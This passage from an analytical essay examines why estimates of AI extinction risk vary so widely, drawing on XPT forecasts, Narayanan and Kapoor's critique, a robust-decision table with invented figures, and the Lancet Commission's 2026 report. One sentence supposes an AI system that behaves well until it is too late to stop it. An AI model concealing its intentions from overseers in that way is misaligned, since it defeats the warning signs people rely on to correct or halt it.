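The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending a trend in deaths from AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but the trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people are worried about.

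The spread of answers within each group supports the charge that the forecasts are guesswork. A quarter of the XPT's AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' explanations and found hardly any quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Participants speculated about it much as other people do.

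Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who doesn't explain her estimates, because her record couldn't show whether she habitually overestimates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

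That conclusion is too strong, because most of the hundred million questions are needed only when the forecasters answer different ones, which makes luck a large part of the comparison. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under the logarithmic rule, and roughly 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. AI forecasters could easily answer that many. But this would only show who is accurate about ordinary rare events, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction would remain.

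Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates, because of who chooses to become an AI researcher or a forecaster, and because a high estimate can signal loyalty to a community. They leave out reasons for underestimating the risk because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for setting policy, but it isn't a fair way to estimate the risk. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI specialists because they think domain experts forecast worse, but there was almost no such gap on the XPT's resolved questions.

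Even an accurate number might do little good. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They also worry about officials who take the numbers literally. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development, even though the estimate may have no basis.

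A reader of the essay also pointed out that the probability depends on what people do about the risk. One can estimate the chance of an asteroid collision if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products controllable partly to sell them. Ord's total for all risks doubles if people mostly ignore the dangers, so an estimate with no stated policy assumption is hard to use for choosing a policy.

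Narayanan and Kapoor still see a role for forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, provided the questions describe something that matters. Metaculus once gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams.

Their later work offers an alternative to arguing about the size of the risk. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly. They want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with aligning AI models as only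 one part. This approach doesn't require a probability of extinction, but it does require judging that resilience would be enough, and someone who puts the risk at 20% will probably disagree.

### Bets and losses

Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who disagree about much else, co-wrote a 2013 paper on the difference between yes-or-no predictions and exposure to open-ended losses. The chance that losses pass a threshold doesn't measure how far past it they go, a distinction that also appears in Taleb's later formula for expected harm.

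A city might lose $100,000 for every resident an epidemic kills, and buy a contract that pays $1.2 billion if more than 10,000 people die. If 12,000 die, the contract covers the whole loss, but if 1.2 million die, it covers 1%. The city could be ruined even if it had an excellent forecast of the chance of passing 10,000 deaths.

This is a good objection to using the forecasting studies' "catastrophe" figures on their own, because the same estimate covers the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of nine-tenths. The objection is weaker against estimates of extinction, which always means losing everyone, so its probability comes closer to describing the whole exposure, at least for people alive now. Taleb's wider advice, to limit exposure to ruin before trying to forecast it, doesn't depend on this distinction.

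### Choosing without an agreed probability

Defenders of probabilities reply that every decision implies one. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk from AI. If the US government values each of its 340 million citizens' lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the programme is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.03%. An official who rejects it must think the risk is lower than that, doubt that the programme would work, or have some other objection. Refusing to state a probability makes the official's reasoning harder to check without making the choice any more neutral.

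This reply is right about spending decisions, but a decision doesn't reveal a single probability, since it also depends on how well the programme would work and what else the money could buy. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about legitimacy, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that officials have hunches and still deny that a hunch justifies restricting other people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader added that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

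Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this. Analysts test each policy under many assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to improve it. The table shows a much simplified version with three invented policies. Extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 points. Adopting safeguards loses 1 point and removes 30% of the risk, and halting AI development loses 20 points and removes 80%. Each cell gives the loss from the policy itself plus the expected loss from the remaining risk.

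| Risk if nobody acts | No action | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| 0.38% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| 3% | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| 20% | 200 | 141 | 60 |

For risks between 0.12% and 3%, safeguards are the best policy or within one point of it, so a minister could adopt them without deciding between the XPT's specialists and superforecasters. But at 20%, safeguards are 81 points worse than a halt. A halt is at most about 19 points worse than the best policy in any row. Someone who wants to keep her largest possible mistake as small as possible would therefore choose safeguards if she leaves out the 20% row and a halt if she includes it.

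Looking for robust policies narrows the dispute about whose estimates to take seriously, but doesn't avoid it. People still have to agree on whether figures like 20% belong in the range, though not on a single number. Some measures do well across almost the whole range because they are cheap or have other benefits. Screening orders for synthetic DNA also guards against ordinary terrorists, and better hospitals would help in any pandemic. The harder choices are about measures that are worth their cost only near the top of the range.

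A government can also prepare an expensive measure and adopt it only if an agreed warning sign appears. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. Waiting for a warning sign works well for dangers that build up visibly, but it would fail if an AI system behaved well until it was too late to stop it.

### The Lancet Commission's figures

In October 2026 a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a report on the century's main threats to health. The commission singled out two that could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Natalia Kanem, who chaired the commission with Christopher Murray, called the risk "non-zero" (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

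The Commission had no historical record to model, so it used the XPT. Its report gave the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI as 0.4% and the AI specialists' as 3%. Printing both was sensible, since an average would have hidden an eightfold disagreement. AI was a late addition to the Commission's work. When IHME (2022), the health research institute that Murray directs, announced the project, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict and several other threats, but not AI.

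*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. The Commission also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. One could say much the same about AI capable of causing extinction, but a tournament had already produced estimates of that risk.

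Those numbers were four years old, and AI had since progressed faster than either group predicted. Anderson contrasts them with later warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. These are individual opinions, and being newer or higher doesn't make them better evidence than the tournament.

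Some later survey estimates were higher than the XPT specialists' and others were lower. In 2023 the median AI author gave 5%, compared with the XPT specialists' 3%, though for a broader outcome. For a catastrophe, LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026, well below the XPT specialists' 12%. Updated figures would probably have widened the range without clearly raising or lowering it. Choosing the XPT also left out existential-risk analysts such as Ord, whose 10% is for a broader outcome.

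The question was also broader than the Commission's category. XPT participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by any route, including a loss of control without malicious intent, while the Commission listed malicious use. A health ministry that used the 3% to plan defences against AI-designed weapons would be counting some risk that those defences can't reduce.

The choice between 0.4% and 3% also affects how AI compares with the other 15 threats on the list. The Commission measured these in years of healthy life that better policy could save between 2025 and 2100. Obesity ranked first, at 23.1 billion. If extinction cost eight billion people 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 320 billion years. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, just above the Commission's one billion threshold for a major threat, and a 3% chance is 9.6 billion.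 AI would need a risk of about 7% to match obesity. The comparison is crude, because it gives no weight to future generations and no policy could remove the whole risk from AI. Still, it shows that a health ministry could reasonably put obesity first using either published figure, but would have to reconsider if it accepted Hubinger's estimate.

Most people will have encountered the finding without these numbers. Euronews' headline, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), would be equally accurate if the risk were 0.4% or 40%. It is a fair example of what Narayanan and Kapoor complained about, an uncertain number turning back into a vague fear.

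The Commission also called for a permanent monitor of global health threats. Its staff could replace the 2022 figures as new surveys come out, ask separately about malicious use and loss of control, and publish the spread of answers within each group alongside the medians.
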